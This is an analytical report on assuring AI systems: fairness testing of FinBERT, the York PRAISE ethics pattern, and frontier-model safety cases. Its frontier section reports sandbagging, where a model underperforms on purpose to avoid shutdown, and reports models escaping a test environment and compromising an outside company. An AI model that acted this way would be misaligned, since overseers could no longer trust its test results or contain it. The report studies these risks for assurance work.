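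Cards also leave out information relevant to fairness. The Indian news dataset lacked information on how its creators collected it or whom it represents. The model card format had no field for results by group, so Sabuncuoglu and colleagues had to enter them under general performance. They therefore designed a separate fairness log, which records the sensitive groups, the model, its correct and incorrect predictions, and the fairness measures for each group. The Alan Turing Institute's *Proactive Monitoring of AI Fairness* describes the accompanying tool, FAID, which keeps further logs for the model, data and risks. The Institute has since archived the project's code repository and says the work continues in the TEA platform.

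In the log format given by *Fairness Reporting*, another chapter of the guide, every measure has a value, a threshold and a field for whether a bigger value is better. Suppose the team measures how often the model recognises good news, and finds a gap of 4 percentage points between the regions. If the threshold is 5 and smaller is better, the model passes. As with the hiring tests, a program can repeat the comparison after every change and block the release if the gap has grown to 7 points. Software teams call this automatic checking continuous integration. *Continuous Delivery of Safe AI* shows how to add the fairness log to the tools engineers already use to track experiments, so that nobody has to pick out the relevant numbers by hand.

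Storing a threshold in the log does not justify it. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues give no thresholds for their experiments, so a program could repeat their measurements but could not determine when to raise an alarm.

### Which groups did the experiments compare?

*Fairness of Large Language Models in Finance* first tests how accurately FinBERT classifies artificial prompts that name countries in the Global South or North. It then examines real Indian financial news, and finally the influence of individual words.

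The Indian dataset has 8,987 items in each of the three sentiment classes, or 26,961 in all. A program that recognises names found information about organisations or countries, such as the Reserve Bank of India or the rupee, in 5,622 items, only 21% of the dataset. Since most financial news mentions a company, a bank or a country, the program may have missed many items, or the team may have run it on only part of the data. Either way, the count covers only the news on which the team tested FinBERT, not the text FinBERT learned from.

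An Indian news source also doesn't always report on India. *Indian Financial News*, a public copy of what appears to be the same dataset, includes items about US consumer spending, Wall Street and Berkshire Hathaway. To compare the regions, the team would have to sort items by subject. *Interpretability tools for improving fairness and equity* suggests that a language model sort the names into South and North and that people check the result.

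Sabuncuoglu and colleagues report no significant difference on three fairness measures across groups in the artificial and real data. They do not give the group sizes or the gaps they found, so the result is hard to use. With 100 items from each region, a test at the usual 5% level would miss a real difference between 62% and 52% accuracy about 70% of the time. Finding no significant difference is good evidence of fairness only if the test was large enough to detect a gap that matters.

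The measures also overlap. Equal opportunity requires the model to recognise good news equally often for each group. Equalised odds requires this too, and also requires the model to mistake other news for good news equally often for each group. The remaining measure, demographic parity, is another name for statistical parity. It makes sense for artificial prompts that are identical except for the country, but not for real news if one region has had a worse year.

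### Does 0.57 accuracy show regional unfairness?

FinBERT labelled 57% of the Indian items correctly, compared with 88% in its developers' original evaluation. Guessing would give 33%, so some of what the model had learned applied to the Indian items, but much less than an investor would want.

Part of the drop probably comes from differences in the text that are unrelated to India. FinBERT's developers trained it to recognise sentiment on 10,000 sentences from analysts' reports. News stories are written differently, and the item that Sabuncuoglu and colleagues print is a summary several sentences long. The summaries in the public copy also look machine-written and contain mistakes. One calls Jerome Powell, then head of the US central bank, "o'connell". Another, of an article about legal precedents, repeats three times a sentence about how vaccines work.

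Some of the dataset's labels are also questionable. One item reports that falling gas prices are "credit positive" for Indian consumers, but its label is negative. Whoever chose the label may have been thinking of gas producers or of the pandemic, which the item also mentions. FinBERT could therefore be marked wrong for a sensible classification.

To separate these explanations, the team would need Northern news summarised and labelled in the same way. If FinBERT also got 57% of American news items right, the kind of text would be enough to explain the drop. If it got 80% right, a gap of 23 percentage points would remain between American and Indian news, and unfamiliar Indian terms would be a likely cause.

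A model trained mainly on American documents may misread Indian news more often because the text is unfamiliar. This may amount to unfair treatment of Indian companies, and it can harm them even if nobody intended it. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. Training on more news of every kind would help if the model struggles with unfamiliar text in general, while training on more Indian text would help if the problem is specific to Indian news.

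Accuracy also doesn't show the direction of the errors, and the original worry was that the model would be too positive about the North. FinBERT got 43 of every 100 Indian items wrong. If about half of those labels were too positive and half too negative, they would add noise to an investment signal without consistently lowering it, but if nearly all were too negative, Indian companies would look worse than they were. A table of true against predicted labels for each region would show the direction of the errors, and the fairness log has room for the necessary counts.

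### Replacing "Europe" with "Africa"

The last experiment used a news item about a 97% fall in new car registrations. Its label was negative, but FinBERT classified it as positive with 100% confidence. An explanation tool, which estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction, suggested that the phrase "across Europe" had pushed the model towards "positive", which would fit the suspected bias towards the North. But when the team replaced "Europe" with other regions, such as Asia and Africa, the prediction stayed positive.

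Sabuncuoglu and colleagues concluded that this was a reliability problem, not a fairness concern. They reasoned that the region can't be the cause because the model makes the same mistake whichever region the item names. Other changes did affect the output. The positive score fell to 0.75 when they moved the cheerful last sentence, about a strong car market supporting the economy, to the beginning. The label became negative when they removed a sentence predicting 1.68 million new registrations.

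The conclusion is reasonable for this word in this item, but it doesn't extend far. The item almost certainly describes Britain, whose national lockdown began on the date it gives, 23 March 2020. The test therefore changed a passing comparison in a story about a Northern country. A score near 100% can also hide an effect. In a simplified two-label model, a wording change that lowers a score from 99.9% to 99.8% would lower a score of 55% to 38%, reversing the label.

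A reliability problem can become a fairness problem if it affects one region more. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues suspect that large numbers influence FinBERT. At the exchange rates in the Indian news, the figure for a sum in rupees is at least 70 times the figure in dollars, so Indian items would contain more large numbers. This is only a possibility, because removing a whole sentence removes its meaning along with its number. The team could test it by converting the currency and changing nothing else.

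Larger studies show that a test on one item establishes little. Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026), in *Towards a More Efficient Bias Detection in Financial Language Models*, changed words for gender, race or physical characteristics in about 17,000 financial sentences, producing 125,161 pairs of original and altered sentences. A different version of FinBERT changed its label in 0.58% of the pairs with only one type of change. The rate was 0.25% for race, which includes nationality. At that rate, a team would need about 1,200 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed label. Some substitutions, such as "assistant" for "CEO", also alter the financial meaning, so a changed label is not always a sign of bias.

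In *Fair Finance*, a master's thesis at Lund University, Fröderberg (2025) compared the scores of headlines that differed only in the part of the world they mentioned. FinBERT tended to score Eastern headlines more positively, while another model, RoBERTa, favoured Western ones. East and West are not the same groups as South and North, but the result is a warning against assuming which way a bias runs. A bank that replaced one model with the other could reverse the bias without noticing unless it repeated the test.

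### What repeated tests can and can't detect

Automatic tests are good at catching changes in the model. If a new version of FinBERT does worse on Southern news, a program can compare the two versions overnight and attach the result to the claim about fairness across regions. The tests need a manageable amount of computing for a small model but can need a lot for a large one. Hadj Kacem and colleagues tried using small models to choose which pairs to test first. In the best case, the first 20% of the pairs revealed 73% of the biased results of FinMA, a much larger model. The small model used in that case has exactly the same bias rates as another small model in every category they report. That would be a strange coincidence, so someone should repeat the experiment before relying on this method to reduce testing.

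Chance can also trigger an alarm. The gap discussed earlier was 4 percentage points, and the threshold was 5. If the team tests 500 items of good news from each region and the model recognises about 60% of them, the margin of error on the gap is about 6 points. A weekly test on fresh samples would then fail more than a third of the time, even if the true gap stayed at 4. People who get that many false alarms soon ignore them. The team could use larger samples, or raise an alarm only after several failures in a row.

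Using the same test items every week would avoid this variation, but the test could miss errors that appear when the news changes. Many of the Indian items date from the coronavirus pandemic, and a model might do well on those but misread stories about a later banking crisis. People have to label new items, or at least check their labels. A program can monitor the share of positive labels for each region without the right answers, but a sudden fall may mean either that the model has changed or that the news is bad.

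People also have to decide what to measure. *Interpretability tools for improving fairness and equity* lists tests that the team had not yet run, such as replacing a famous company's name with an obscure one, or comparing large companies with small ones. If the unfairness is towards small companies everywhere, a nightly comparison of South with North will not reveal it. *Fairness Metadata Management Flow* therefore recommends regular audits and feedback from stakeholders alongside the automatic updates.

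### When systems help to produce their own evidence

AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, leave extensive records of what they do. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests whether these records are enough to answer questions about a particular decision, such as who acted, with what authority and under which policy. In 75% of 64 artificial cases, simple checks that looked only for the presence of a record, or for the correct format, judged the evidence more sufficient than it was. The paper's own method, which examines each question separately, never overrated the evidence, but a method that rejected all evidence wouldn't either, and the paper's method was right only 56% of the time on average. Solozobov also built the cases and wrote the rules for the right answers, so the 75% doesn't show how often real records fall short.

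An entry in the fairness log can have a value in every field without recording how many items the team tested or how it assigned them to regions. A program that checks only whether the entry exists would accept "no significant difference" without those details. A more useful program would reject any entry that lacks the sample size, the margin of error or the model version.

*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) considers systems that write code, test it and explain their own actions. A fluent explanation from such a system may have little to do with what caused its behaviour, so Dykstra wants evidence that people can inspect and that is independent of the system being assessed. The same concern arises if a bank uses one language model both to label the news and to sort it into South and North. If the model fails to recognise a little-known African company, it may misread the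 story and also leave it out of the Southern group, so the error would not show up in the comparison. A second model might share the weakness, so people would still need to check a sample of the sorting.

Dykstra also proposes recording the assumptions behind each piece of evidence and withdrawing the evidence when an assumption fails. One proposed measure is invalidation latency, which for an assurance case would be the time between an assumption failing and the case reflecting it. For the sentiment system, the assumptions might include the version of FinBERT, the age of the test news and traders' use of the labels as only one signal among many. A program can detect a new version at once and mark the old results as out of date, but it probably can't detect that traders have started to trade on the labels alone. If the bank asks traders how they use the labels only once a year, the case could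 rest on a false assumption for up to twelve months.

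## The York ethics argument: fairness as a just distribution of benefits and risks

A bank that uses a language model to read financial news saves money, but when the model misreads a story, the companies in it may lose investment. Equalising the model's errors across regions would not change this split. In *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2024), all at the University of York, propose PRAISE (principles-based ethics assurance), a pattern in which a team has to argue about who gains from a system and who bears its risks.

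The top claim is that using the system for its purpose, in its intended context, is ethically acceptable. Here, "ethically acceptable" means that the people affected "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". Fairness is addressed one level down, in the claim that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are equitably distributed. The top claim is about use so that it covers both misuse of a well-designed system and unethical development, which good use doesn't make up for.

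### Four principles and a supporting one

The pattern is based on four principles from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no unjustified harm), respect for autonomy, and justice. Porter and colleagues chose them because they cover most of the values in the many lists of AI principles published by governments and companies, and because their use in medicine suggests that people without philosophical training can work with them.

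For beneficence, the team has to list every group that should benefit and show what kind of benefit each group gets, how likely it is, how much it matters to that group, and that someone will keep checking that it materialises. The argument for non-maleficence has the same form, with hazards in place of benefits and severity in place of importance. Besides injury, hazards include anxiety, loss of privacy, loss of work and environmental damage. Porter and colleagues also put discrimination under non-maleficence. They accept that it is usually considered an injustice, but find it more practical to treat a biased model as a possible source of harm.

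The autonomy argument covers only people close to the system. The team argues that the system doesn't unduly nudge or deceive these people, that it responds to things they would consider relevant, that they can give informed consent, and that they can physically stop it or take control. If individual consent isn't feasible, Porter and colleagues would accept consent from a trustworthy regulator.

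Each of these arguments produces a table, which Porter and colleagues call a matrix, and the justice argument uses all three. Transparency supports every part, since nobody can judge a claim about risk without information on how the team made its decisions and how the system works. Porter and colleagues take their standard for transparency from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for conversation: information should be sufficient, true, relevant and clearly put. They don't make transparency a core principle because disclosure can also do harm, for instance when a developer hides an awkward fact in too much detail.

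### A robo-taxi service in a city centre

Porter and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an imaginary driverless taxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide. The table combines their three matrices, but the entries on limits to taxi drivers' and workers' autonomy are this report's own.

| Group | Benefits | Remaining risks | Limits on autonomy |
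|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Mobility, convenience, cheaper travel | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | The taxi might stop for a drunken stag party when someone is travelling alone at night |
| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, cameras, a model that recognises some groups less well | No individual consent; the taxis may nudge them into changing their habits |
| Human taxi drivers | None | Loss of work | No say in whether the service starts |
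| Workers who build and run the taxis | Pay | Exploitation in the supply chain | Little control over how they work |
| Developer and operator | Profit | Financial, legal and reputational losses | Not considered |
| City council | Efficiency, lower costs | None specified | Not considered |

In the first of the justice argument's three steps, the team looks for unacceptable combinations of roles, an idea from Hansson's *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018). In York's version, no group may bear only risk, any group that bears risk for minimal benefit must be compensated, and nobody at risk may have their autonomy unduly limited. The taxi drivers fail the first condition. If the team cannot remove such a combination by changing the system, its surroundings or its use, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that nobody should deploy the system.

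Next, the team asks whether the service would entrench existing inequalities. Passengers as a whole may benefit even though disabled passengers cannot get into the vehicles. Residents on low incomes may have to go further to find affordable transport.

Finally, specialists and the people affected, or their representatives, discuss the remaining distribution of benefits and risks. They use reflective equilibrium, a procedure Porter and colleagues adapt from the philosopher John Rawls. Participants move back and forth between their intuitive judgements, ethical principles and practical facts, and adjust the plan until nobody has to make an "unpalatable" compromise to endorse it. In the robo-taxi example, they might agree on condition that the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if air quality falls below a set level, and that the drivers get retraining or other jobs.

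As an invented example, suppose the service saves 40,000 regular passengers £200 a year each, while 300 taxi drivers each lose £15,000 a year. The passengers gain £8 million and the drivers lose £4.5 million, so the city is £3.5 million better off. That surplus does not make the service acceptable under the York pattern, because the drivers still bear only risk. A levy on fares could fund full compensation for the drivers and still leave each passenger £87.50 a year better off. The drivers could still reasonably object if the payments stopped after one year while their losses continued, and retraining would answer that objection only if it led to jobs.

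### Why equal error rates are not enough

Statistical fairness measures don't take into account how often people meet a system or what they get from it. For a pedestrian, the yearly risk is roughly:

risk = encounters with a taxi × chance that it fails to see the person × chance of injury if it does

Equal error rates equalise only the middle factor. Suppose the product of the last two factors is 1 in 100 million for every ethnic group. Someone who lives beside the station and meets ten taxis a day has a yearly risk of about 1 in 27,000, while someone who meets one a day has a risk of about 1 in 270,000. The software would still pass any test that compared its error rates across ethnic groups. Whether the distribution is just depends on what the people beside the station get in return, and on whether they were already worse off.

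The matrices can also hide differences between groups that an error-rate test would reveal. If all pedestrians share one row, a model that fails to detect dark-skinned pedestrians more often than others may still appear to make pedestrians safer overall. A team therefore needs results for each group as evidence for the non-maleficence argument.

### Dora, an automated caller in the NHS

Dora, the first real system the pattern was applied to, telephones patients, asks about their symptoms and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. Its best-studied use is after cataract surgery. In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) worked through the pattern for Dora in four workshops. Three of the six authors worked for Ufonia, which makes Dora, and 12 NHS trusts had commissioned the system by then.

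The evidence that Dora benefits patients and hospitals was good. Compared with an ophthalmologist who did not know its decisions, Dora had a specificity of 86% and a sensitivity of 94%, so it missed about 6 in every 100 patients who concerned the specialist. Of 742 patients who completed a call in routine use, 445 needed no appointment with a clinician. In another study, 170 patients with an average age of 76 gave Dora a median score of 9 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it.

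The workshops were more useful for identifying effects on clinicians. Dora might relieve them of repetitive calls, or it might leave them with only the difficult patients and burn them out faster. Trainees might get less practice. Individual clinicians generally have no say in whether their hospital uses Dora, yet they may take the blame when it is wrong. Kaas and colleagues call this the risk of becoming a "moral crumple zone", which is similar to the "liability sink" in the work on the diabetes tool. The pattern is poorly suited to this problem because Porter and colleagues left responsibility out as too complex and expect a separate argument to cover it.

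Letting clinicians step into live calls would give them more control but could reduce Dora's capacity, and much of its value comes from calling perhaps 80 patients at once. The participants noted that NHS clinicians already follow many procedures they did not choose, so not being able to step in might not be an "undue" limit on their control. They left the question open, and they found no clearly unacceptable combination of roles, but only by assuming that the limits were tolerable. Comparing Dora with normal practice is a natural way to start, but it makes existing constraints the standard, and the justice argument is supposed to be a way of questioning existing inequalities.

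The other trade-off concerned patients whom Dora cannot serve well, such as those who speak little English or have a cognitive impairment. They may still benefit from shorter waits, since the average wait for follow-up in one cataract service fell from six weeks towards a target of three to four. The participants still suggested letting patients choose a human caller, giving them a number to ring, and having the hospital or Ufonia reinvest some of the savings in staff. They could not have identified these patients from an error rate, because it excludes people who never get a call. It also excludes the 273 of 1,015 calls in the routine-use study that patients did not answer or complete.

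Kaas and colleagues present these results as interim. They still planned to bring in patient representatives, frontline clinicians, managers and regulators, so mainly researchers and the developer's staff had judged whether patients and clinicians could reasonably object. The University of York's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* page describes the framework as a possible "gold standard" and gives Dora as its example. One unfinished case is too little evidence for that description, but it does show that a team can use the pattern and that doing so can draw attention to problems the developer had examined less closely.

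### Who decides which distribution is just?

People who agree on every entry in the matrices may still disagree about what to do. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) lists possible rules for deciding, including choosing the option that is best for the worst-off and choosing the one with the greatest total benefit. In the robo-taxi example, the second rule would allow the service without compensation. The first might direct compensation to residents on low incomes, if they are poorer than the drivers even after the drivers lose their work.

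Porter and colleagues leave the final judgement to the participants rather than choosing a single rule, and acknowledge that those with "the deepest pockets" could dominate. Rawls's safeguard was to have people reason behind a veil of ignorance, as if they did not know their place in society. Porter and colleagues doubt that people in a meeting can do this. They recommend strong representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion on what everyone could accept. These are sensible precautions, but Porter and colleagues don't say who should appoint the ethicist, or what happens if the developer pays the ethicist's fee.

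The York version of the role check also leaves out some of Hansson's concern with power. Hansson sorts people into those exposed to a risk, those who benefit and those who decide. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025), which applies the method to systems that process blockchain transactions, singles out people who decide and benefit without comparable exposure, because that position encourages risk-taking and weakens accountability. York's three conditions protect people at risk but don't address people in this position. A team could easily add a condition that does. For Dora, the team would have to ask whether the hospital managers who choose the system and benefit from the savings also share the blame for its mistakes.

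### Can one person's gain make up for another's risk?

The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* sets out the usual objection to considering only total risks and benefits, which is that a large enough advantage to one person can then justify any disadvantage to another. Slides on the website of KTH, Hansson's university, describe weighing total risks against total benefits as a "myth" about risk decisions. Porter and colleagues largely agree, since they require some benefit or compensation for each group that bears risk.

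But benefits and risks are still added up within each group. If 1% of pedestrians use wheelchairs and the taxis make the streets more dangerous for them, pedestrians as a group can still show a net benefit. The check for entrenched inequalities should catch this if somebody thinks of wheelchair users. The medical tool with 98% accuracy has the same problem, and the remedy is similar, which is to split the rows until the people in each one face roughly the same benefits and risks.

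Kaas and colleagues also point out that there is no common scale for a clinician's autonomy, a patient's health and a hospital's savings. The York researchers also lack agreed ways to measure many of the entries, including psychological harm. Porter and colleagues reply that a team can record the uncertainty in the matrices and consider it in the discussion. Recording the uncertainty is more honest than inventing a score, but two competent groups could then accept different distributions for the same system.

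The York definition of acceptability draws on contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that people should follow principles nobody could reasonably reject. Risk makes the comparison harder because philosophers disagree about whether a person's objection should depend on the risk beforehand or the harm that actually results. Suppose robo-taxis save everyone in a city of 200,000 a lot of time but cause one extra serious injury a year. Beforehand, each resident accepts a 1 in 200,000 risk for a real convenience, much as people do when they drive. But once someone has lost a leg, that loss seems more important than the time saved by any other resident.

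Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, finds both answers unsatisfactory. Judging by prior risk gives too much importance to whether anyone knows who the victim will be. If the residents knew the victim's name in advance, that person's objection would be far stronger, although the injury would be the same. Judging by outcomes can rule out risks that most people find acceptable, and would seem to forbid much ordinary traffic. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under, while Steuwer considers the contrast between prospects and outcomes unhelpful. The York matrices record how likely and how severe each harm is, so in practice they are closer to judging by prior risk. A team could give some weight to outcomes by deciding before the launch how it will compensate anyone who is injured.

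### Must reasonable people agree?

Porter and colleagues require only that no objection would be reasonable, since anyone can object to anything. Following Scanlon, they count people as reasonable if those people want a conclusion that others with the same aim could also accept. A taxi company that opposed every possible service to protect its profits would fail this test, while a driver who asked for retraining would probably pass.

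Actual agreement is therefore imperfect evidence. Participants may agree because they are tired, badly informed or dependent on the developer for work, or refuse for selfish reasons. As with the diabetes tool, a record of what the team changed after objections would be better evidence. The Dora workshops produced a list of proposed changes, but Kaas and colleagues do not report that Ufonia or the hospitals had made them.

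The argument can also become circular. Its top claim, that nobody could reasonably reject the system, rests on the distribution being equitable. If the team then calls the distribution equitable because nobody in the room could reasonably reject it, the argument has no independent support. Philosophers raise a similar worry about contractualism itself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether the theory is circular or redundant. The York pattern partly avoids the problem because the team can check for unacceptable role combinations and entrenched inequalities without first deciding whether the whole distribution is acceptable.

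Munn makes a more general criticism, calling ethical principles for AI meaningless, isolated from engineering and toothless. Porter and colleagues reply that their pattern defines its terms, allows for trade-offs and includes detailed technical work, such as checking where training data came from. On enforcement, they expect regulators to rely increasingly on principles. But that depends on what regulators choose to do, and a company can still abandon a PRAISE case if it dislikes the conclusion. Porter and colleagues claim only that the principles are a promising way to organise the argument, neither necessary nor sufficient for an ethical system.

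Porter and colleagues are least sure about whom to include. The miners who dig up the metals for the taxis bear risks, and people born decades from now may too, but a case that covered everyone would never be finished. They warn that narrowing the scope to keep the work manageable can become "wilful myopia". A practical compromise would be to list the excluded groups in the case, with a reason for each, so that critics can challenge the omissions.

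### The BIG argument: joining ethics to technical safety

The robo-taxi table lists "injury" as one entry, but the evidence behind it would fill a safety case of its own. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) connects the ethics argument to the safety case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument is balanced because it covers safety alongside issues such as privacy and equity, and integrated because readers can trace the links between its ethical, social and technical parts. It is grounded in established safety practice, including attention to context and more demanding assurance for greater risks.

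York already had methods for the technical parts. SACE covers the safety of an autonomous system in a complex environment, and AMLAS covers a machine-learning component inside such a system. In the robo-taxi case, the ethical argument might include the claim that the remaining risk to pedestrians is tolerable. The system argument would support this by showing that the taxi as a whole, with its brakes, sensors and remote operators, keeps collisions below an agreed rate. To meet that rate, the pedestrian detector might be required to miss no more than 1 in 10,000 people at 30 metres in every group the team has identified. The component argument would then use training data and test results to show that the detector meets this requirement.

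The links also work in the other direction. If tests show that the detector misses 3 in 10,000 wheelchair users, the engineers have to revise the risk matrix as well as the safety case, and the people who agreed to the old distribution may not agree to the new one. Without the link, a safety team could record the result as within the overall limit, and the ethics team might never hear of it.

Habli and colleagues intend the BIG argument for general-purpose AI as well as narrow systems. Engineers can derive requirements for a pedestrian detector from its known task, but a general-purpose model may have hazardous capabilities that nobody specified, and people use it in settings its developer did not foresee. The argument therefore places particular emphasis on hazardous behaviour that emerges from advanced capabilities and open-ended use.

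Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise safety cases for the most capable models because they concentrate on tests shortly before release and pay too little attention to earlier decisions about design and training. They point out that aerospace engineers don't consider an aircraft safe merely because it didn't crash in tests. The comparison is a fair criticism of relying on tests alone. But engineers understand how a wing produces lift much better than anyone understands how training produces a model's abilities, so evidence of careful design can't yet support a safety claim as strongly for a language model as for an aircraft.

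The ethical half of the argument is also harder to make for general-purpose models. A team can fill in the York matrices only if it knows who will use the system, where and for what, and the developer of a general-purpose model knows this for few of the model's uses. The developer would have to share the work with the organisations that build on the model. It could argue about the model's hazardous capabilities once, and each organisation could argue about its own stakeholders. A hospital with a telephone assistant built on such a model would still have to consider its own patients and clinicians, and would need to revisit its assurance case whenever the developer replaced the model.

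## Frontier AI models: arguing that risk is acceptable

The developer of a general-purpose model can't list everyone who will use it, but can argue that the model lacks a particular dangerous ability, whoever the user is. Researchers call this an inability argument. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked one out in full for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, where "frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. They chose inability because it is the simplest argument for safety and developers were already relying on it, often implicitly.

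Goemans and colleagues did not think a case covering every risk over a model's whole life was feasible yet. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a broader case, though only as an illustration, which sets a red line for each of several dangerous capabilities and gives evidence that the model does not cross it.

### From an attack scenario to a test score

The top claim of the cyber case is that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues divide it into a claim about conventional attacks, which experts understand well enough to test for, and a claim about novel attacks, which nobody can list in advance. The developer can only watch for novel attacks, revise the case when one appears and, in an emergency, take the model offline.

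For conventional attacks, the developer describes risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the example the template develops in full, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as power grid software. The supporting claim is that the AI model can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier of attacker.

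Since nobody can try this on a real power grid, the developer needs proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver uses hacking skills to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. A program can mark the answers. The table shows the argument down to the test results, with some of the defeaters that Goemans and colleagues identify.

| Step | What the developer claims | Evidence | Defeater |
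|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of attack | Novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk | Monitoring, a plan for revising the case, an emergency plan | Harm spreads faster than the developer can react, or the developer is reluctant to withdraw a product |
| Risk models | The model can't raise a non-expert to apprentice level | Experts' research on threats | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| Proxy tasks | A score below the threshold means that this risk model is of no concern | Expert opinion, and trials of how people at each level perform | The developer picks tasks that the model does badly |
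| Test results | The score is below the threshold, and the testers got the best out of the model | Results, independent review, further training of the model on solved examples | Attackers have better data, or the model underperforms on purpose |

To illustrate the last two steps with invented numbers, suppose apprentices solve 40% of the exercises and non-experts 10%. In a trial, non-experts using the model succeed in 16 of 50 attempts, or 32%, so the developer concludes that the model doesn't raise them to apprentice level. But the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the true rate could be 45%. The developer would need a larger trial or a lower threshold. The non-experts have also tripled their success rate without reaching the next tier. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the template doesn't yet cover AI that makes attacks more frequent or larger in scale.

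The template starts with the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This reasoning is less convincing when attackers differ in skill. A model that gives one good idea and nine bad ones will mostly mislead a novice, but an expert can pick out the good one. Developers should therefore test whether a model helps experts even if it has failed to help novices.

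A low test score shows very little unless testers have tried hard to get the model's best performance. They have to try different prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and train it further on examples, until more effort brings little improvement. Goemans and colleagues also discuss sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly, for instance to avoid being shut down. In 2024 they considered this very unlikely with the models of the time.

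Another weakness is that the template treats each claim as simply true or false. Goemans and colleagues would like future cases to give probabilities. If a case needs ten claims to hold, and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a reader who found every claim convincing could still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

### When the model has the ability

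The inability claim about cyberattacks is no longer credible for the leading models of 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes defenders using Claude models to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models escaped their test environment and compromised an outside company's systems during internal evaluations. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), by August OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards.

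The template is still useful, because a developer that followed it honestly would find scores above the threshold and have to withdraw the claim. An inability argument can still work for a smaller model, or for a danger that models are further from posing. But it needs an expiry date, because new tools or further training can give an existing model abilities it lacked when the developer tested it.

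Once a model has the ability to cause harm, the developer has to argue that safeguards keep people from using that ability, or that the model will reliably behave well. Both are harder to argue than inability, which holds even if a user removes every safeguard. A claim about safeguards has to cover all the ways people might try to get round them.

### Comparison, threshold or guideline

Developers can also use other arguments. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and sorted the arguments by how they support a claim. This report adds the objections in the last column to their scheme.

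| Argument | What the developer argues | An obvious objection |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative | The system is no worse than a baseline, such as human staff or the previous version | Nobody has shown that the baseline is acceptable |
| Risk threshold | The estimated risk is below an agreed limit | The estimate or the limit may be arbitrary |
| Guideline | The system follows a safety framework, and no system that follows it poses unacceptable risk | The second premise needs evidence of its own |
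| Demonstrative | Several layers of protection each meet their criteria | One cause may defeat every layer |
| Causal | Engineers found the cause of a past failure and removed it | The failure may have had another cause |
| Capability-oriented | The system can't do the harm, or restrictions stop it | Abilities grow and restrictions fail |

Lee and colleagues also have a normative category for arguments that a system conforms to accepted standards. They allow categories to overlap, so the guideline argument appears there too.

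Their review supports the objection to comparisons. Studies often claimed that a system was no worse than some baseline without saying whether anyone had assured the baseline. One of Lee and colleagues' own examples is an argument that a new language model is safe because it does as well on safety tests as widely used models. This argument is good only if those models are safe.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can also let small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose a developer accepts an update if its rate of harmful answers is at most 10% higher than the previous version's. Each update may pass, but after eight of them the rate could be about 2.1 times the original (1.1⁸). The developer can prevent this by comparing every update with the same version.

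### A demonstration with government tenders

Lee and colleagues demonstrate their approach on a system for assessing bids for government contracts. Normally two people score each bid independently. In the pilot, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o replaces one of them. Because no correct scores exist for comparison, the top claim is that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one.

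The evidence comes from 200 artificial tenders. On average, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and pairs of one human and the AI were inconsistent 2.8% of the time. Lee and colleagues base a comparative argument on this difference of −0.2 percentage points. They add a threshold argument that 2.8% is below a limit of 5%, and they conclude that the government can safely adopt the system.

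If inconsistency means the share of tenders on which two reviewers disagree, a sample of 200 is too small to show that the rate is below the limit. The reported 2.8% is between five and six tenders, and a standard 95% interval extends to about 6%, which is above the limit. The limit itself is also ambiguous. In Lee and colleagues' general pattern it is the largest acceptable difference from the baseline, but in the demonstration they compare it with the AI pair's own rate. A tolerance of five points above the baseline would allow inconsistency to rise from 3% to 8%.

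More importantly, reviewers can be consistent and still unfair. As with the heart scans, reviewers who share a bias, for instance against small suppliers, will agree closely. Lee and colleagues say they also measured fairness deviation but report no figure for it, so the argument covers reliability much better than the other two properties in the top claim.

They chose not to develop a normative argument, because procurement policy already accepts review by two people. This policy justifies the choice of baseline but not the 5% limit. It also does not establish whether the reason for having two reviewers still applies when one is a model that may make the same mistake on every similar bid.

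### A numerical target and a duty to reduce risk further

Safety engineers set numerical limits on risk in several ways. They may require that a new technology add very little to the existing death rate, that it be at least as safe as the system it replaces, or that it cause fewer accidents than people doing the same job. They also use the criterion that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which has no fixed number but requires a developer to adopt any safety measure whose benefit justifies its cost.

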